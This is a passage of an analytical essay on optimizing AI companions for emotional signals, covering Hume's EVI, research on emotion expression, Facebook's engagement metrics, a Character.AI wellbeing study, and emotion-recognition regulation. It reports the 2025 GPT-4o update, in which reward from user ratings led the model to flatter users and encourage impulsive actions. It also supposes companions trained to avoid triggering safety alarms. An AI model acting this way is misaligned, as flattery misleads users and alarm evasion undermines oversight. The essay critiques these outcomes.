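Most of Hume's published results concern how much people like its products. Cowen's *Introducing EVI 3* describes tests in which participants talked to EVI 3 and to OpenAI's GPT-4o for one to three minutes and tried to get the AI to say something interesting, as instructed. They rated EVI 3 higher on all seven qualities, including empathy and amusement. In another test, participants acted out one of nine emotions, and EVI 3 recognized eight of the nine better than GPT-4o did. Acted emotions are a generous test because the speaker is trying to be understood, unlike someone who is hiding a bad day.

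Customer stories report that, after four weeks, drivers preferred assistants with more personality (Wang, *Voice AI for Automotive UX*), and that shoppers for products such as scented candles were more satisfied with an empathic assistant (Hume AI). A coaching service for adults with ADHD adopted EVI because people were not staying with its text-based tools (Wang, *Voice AI for Mental Health Coaching*). Retention is a reasonable business goal, but it is the kind of measure that Cowen set out to replace.

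Hume AI encourages its customers to judge their products by users' wellbeing. The figures it gives in the same article are for usage. Users had more than a million conversations totalling nearly two million minutes, an average of about two minutes each, although many lasted more than 30 minutes.

The closest thing to a wellbeing result comes from EverFriends, a companion app for older people that uses EVI. Hume AI's *Voice AI for Eldercare* reports that 90% of users in a five-week pilot said they felt less lonely. It doesn't give the number of users or mention a comparison group. In the week-long companion trial described earlier, loneliness also fell among people who only answered daily check-ins, so I want to know how much of the improvement in the pilot came from somebody taking an interest in the users.

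### Whether expressions reveal feelings

Hume's approach depends on how reliably expressions reveal emotion, which psychologists have debated for decades. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on facial movements and emotion, and concluded that typical studies miss how much expressions vary in real life. Many people believe that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. But people may widen their eyes in anger or in surprise, and an observer needs the context to tell which, as Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* notes.

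A later study gave professional actors detailed scenarios instead of asking amateurs to look sad. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that the actors' faces showed only three of 13 emotion categories with even moderate reliability and specificity: fear, happiness and surprise. Sadness, probably the most important emotion for a companion to recognize, was not among them.

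Cowen and three colleagues replied to the 2019 review. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they argued that expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one, and that researchers should measure voice, head and body movements as well as faces. Both sides therefore reject a simple mapping of six expressions to six emotions, but they disagree about how much researchers can infer about emotion from a richer set of measurements.

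Research in Cowen's tradition has since produced some strong results. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people's average facial reactions to each of 2,185 emotional videos predicted their average feelings about it very well.

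Researchers disagree about how many dimensions emotion has. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* uses Cowen's work to show how the number a team finds can depend on its method. It also reports Barrett's suggestion that Cowen's statistical technique tends to recover the categories researchers started with.

For a companion, the word "average" matters more. The study of videos also found large differences between individuals, and averaging hides them. Suppose that the video accounts for only 5% of the variation in people's expressions, and that personal habits and chance account for the rest. In the average expression of 100 viewers, the variation due to habits and chance shrinks a hundredfold, so the video accounts for

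0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 84%

An advertiser testing a film on 100 people could rely on that average, but a companion has only one user, and 95% of what it measured in that user's face or voice would still reflect habits and chance.

*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) helps clarify the dispute by separating what expressions people produce, how accurately others read the feeling behind an expression, and how others respond to its outward appearance, whatever the person feels. Hume's scores mainly concern appearance. Hume AI's *About the Science* says that the labels are proxies for how people tend to label patterns of behaviour, and that developers should not treat them as direct inferences of emotional experience. Even if Cowen is right on every disputed point, a companion optimized for those scores would be rewarded when its user sounded happy to a stranger,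 whether or not the user felt happy.

### Facebook's happiness index

Facebook tried something similar with text. In 2010 Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, presented an index of "gross national happiness" based on the status updates of about 100 million Americans. Software counted positive words such as "happy" and negative words such as "sad", and the index for a day was

(P − average P) / SD of P − (N − average N) / SD of N

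where P and N are that day's average shares of positive and negative words. The index had a sensible weekly cycle and rose on public holidays, although "Happy Thanksgiving" contains a positive word whatever the writer thinks of the relatives.

Kramer also compared the measure with individual users' scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The correlation was about 0.17, so the measure accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in scores, similar to the result for phone activity.

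In 2014 Wang, Kosinski, Stillwell and Rust tested the national index more directly by comparing it over time with life satisfaction scores from people who had filled in the same scale through a Facebook app called myPersonality. The index didn't track life satisfaction, and they concluded that it was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing. Their own daily averages were noisy because they had far fewer questionnaires than there were status updates. The index covered 100 million people, so it had almost no random error, and its remaining error comes from the difference between what people write for their friends and how they are doing.

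Facebook also tested whether it could change how many positive and negative words people used in their posts. For one week in 2012, it hid some posts containing positive or negative words from the news feeds of randomly chosen users in a sample of 689,003. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. When Kramer and two colleagues published the experiment in 2014, many people objected that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part.

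The effect was tiny, and the researchers interpreted it as emotions spreading from person to person. But they measured only words. Someone whose feed is full of bad news may feel no worse but decide not to post about a holiday that day. Hiding negative posts also made people's own posts slightly more positive, so a company that wanted a higher happiness index could have raised it a little by hiding friends' negative posts.

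### Comments as a proxy for meaningful contact

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change every user's news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and viewing. The stated goal was to improve users' wellbeing, and Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. A month earlier, the company's researchers had argued that people tend to feel worse after passively consuming social media and better when they exchange messages and comments with people they know.

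Facebook could not measure how meaningful interactions were, so it counted them using a points system. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* described the system in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected.

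Before that adjustment, a photo of a new baby with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post about immigration with ten likes and 20 long, furious comments would earn 610.

According to the documents, Facebook's data scientists warned that the change had unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and found misinformation, toxicity and violence to be unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Goodhart's law operated here through people's adaptation, as publishers and parties learned what the signal rewarded and produced more of it.

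In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight it gave to predicted reshares for posts about politics and health. Staff proposed extending this to other subjects, but according to internal notes, Zuckerberg did not want to do so if it meant a material loss in the company's "meaningful social interactions" metric. By then the company was protecting the metric from changes intended to improve the interactions it was supposed to measure.

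*The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, and that posts attracting the angry face were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry face's weight in stages, to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

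Facebook replied that any optimization would be exploited, and that it had a team to find and limit the abuse. A spokesperson also said that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, since partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. An experiment around the 2020 American election offers some support for this. Academics working with the company removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not become measurably less polarized.

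That reply is about polarization, but the original promise was about wellbeing. The leaked documents show that the company chose a proxy because it was associated with wellbeing, then used that proxy to manage the feed. They don't establish that the 2018 change made the average user unhappier.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said the model had tried to please people by validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

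OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations seemed to make the flattery worse.

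Before release, results from automated tests and a small user trial of the new version looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the trial users seemed to like the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the other numbers looked good.

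OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the thumbs-up reward from the other changes, so its explanation is an informed judgment. It fits the randomized trials in which people preferred flattering chatbots. If it is right, the ratings caused trouble even though they were only one of several rewards and came from real users who mostly wanted good answers.

Users give a thumbs-up on purpose. If OpenAI had used a pleased tone of voice as the signal instead, the flattery would presumably still have earned reward, including from users who never press feedback buttons.

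The episode ended within days because the behaviour was ridiculous and people could post screenshots of it. If a companion gradually became a little too soothing, in different ways for different users, they would have little to post.

### A year with Character.AI

Continued use can also look like a sign of wellbeing, since people don't normally keep returning to something that makes them miserable. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how use relates to wellbeing over a much longer period than the chatbot trials did. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured wellbeing by averaging six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

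Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people with heavier use at the follow-up had lower wellbeing, after adjusting for initial wellbeing. The indirect association between early use and later wellbeing, through later use, was −0.03 standard deviations for intensity of use (roughly −0.04 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale) and −0.02 for both companionship and disclosing personal matters. Early use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

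The team's explanation is that time with chatbots displaces time with people. More intensive users reported less contact in person (−0.17), and people with less contact had lower wellbeing (0.15 for each standard deviation). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02. The association that remained after accounting for contact was −0.06. It was not statistically significant, but taken at face value it means that contact explained only about a quarter of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that contact was the main explanation.

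The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, contact and wellbeing at the same time, which seriously limits causal conclusions, since people may have turned to Character.AI because they were lonely or unhappy. The team asked about contact only at the follow-up, so it can't tell whether anyone's contact had fallen. When it replaced follow-up use with simulated values for earlier in the year, the association stayed negative but weakened as the values moved closer to use at the start, as one would expect if unhappiness and heavy use simply tend to occur together.

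The dropout rate was 62.9%. Much of the dropout occurred because almost 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment site. But people with higher wellbeing and people who used chatbots more intensively were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, which can't remove bias from factors they did not measure.

The dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure covers only the people who came back, so part of the difference must reflect who returned.

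The study is still useful evidence about retention as a target. Each standard deviation increase in initial intensity of use nearly doubled the odds that a returning participant was still using chatbots a year later, but the intensive users were, if anything, doing slightly worse than the others.

### Rules on reading emotions

European law mostly restricts the reading of emotions. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heartbeat, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to tell the people exposed to it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027.

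A companion that estimates its user's mood from their voice at home therefore falls under the Act's high-risk rules rather than its ban. One that uses only typed messages falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, even though text may well reveal more about mood.

The Act separately restricts optimization by banning manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, when these distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would presumably cover a companion that told a recovering addict to take drugs, but probably not one that left its users slightly less satisfied with their friends.

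In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for humanlike AI services that would require providers to assess users' emotional states and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user talked about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

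This uses the signal as a warning, and the draft included some safeguards against providers using it as an optimization target. It prohibited services designed to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required providers to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations or sensitive personal information.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California introduced a similar requirement in January 2026. Neither law requires companies to estimate users' everyday mood.

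Even a legally required alarm could give companies a reason to train their AI companions not to trigger it, if a regulator judged the companies by how often it went off.
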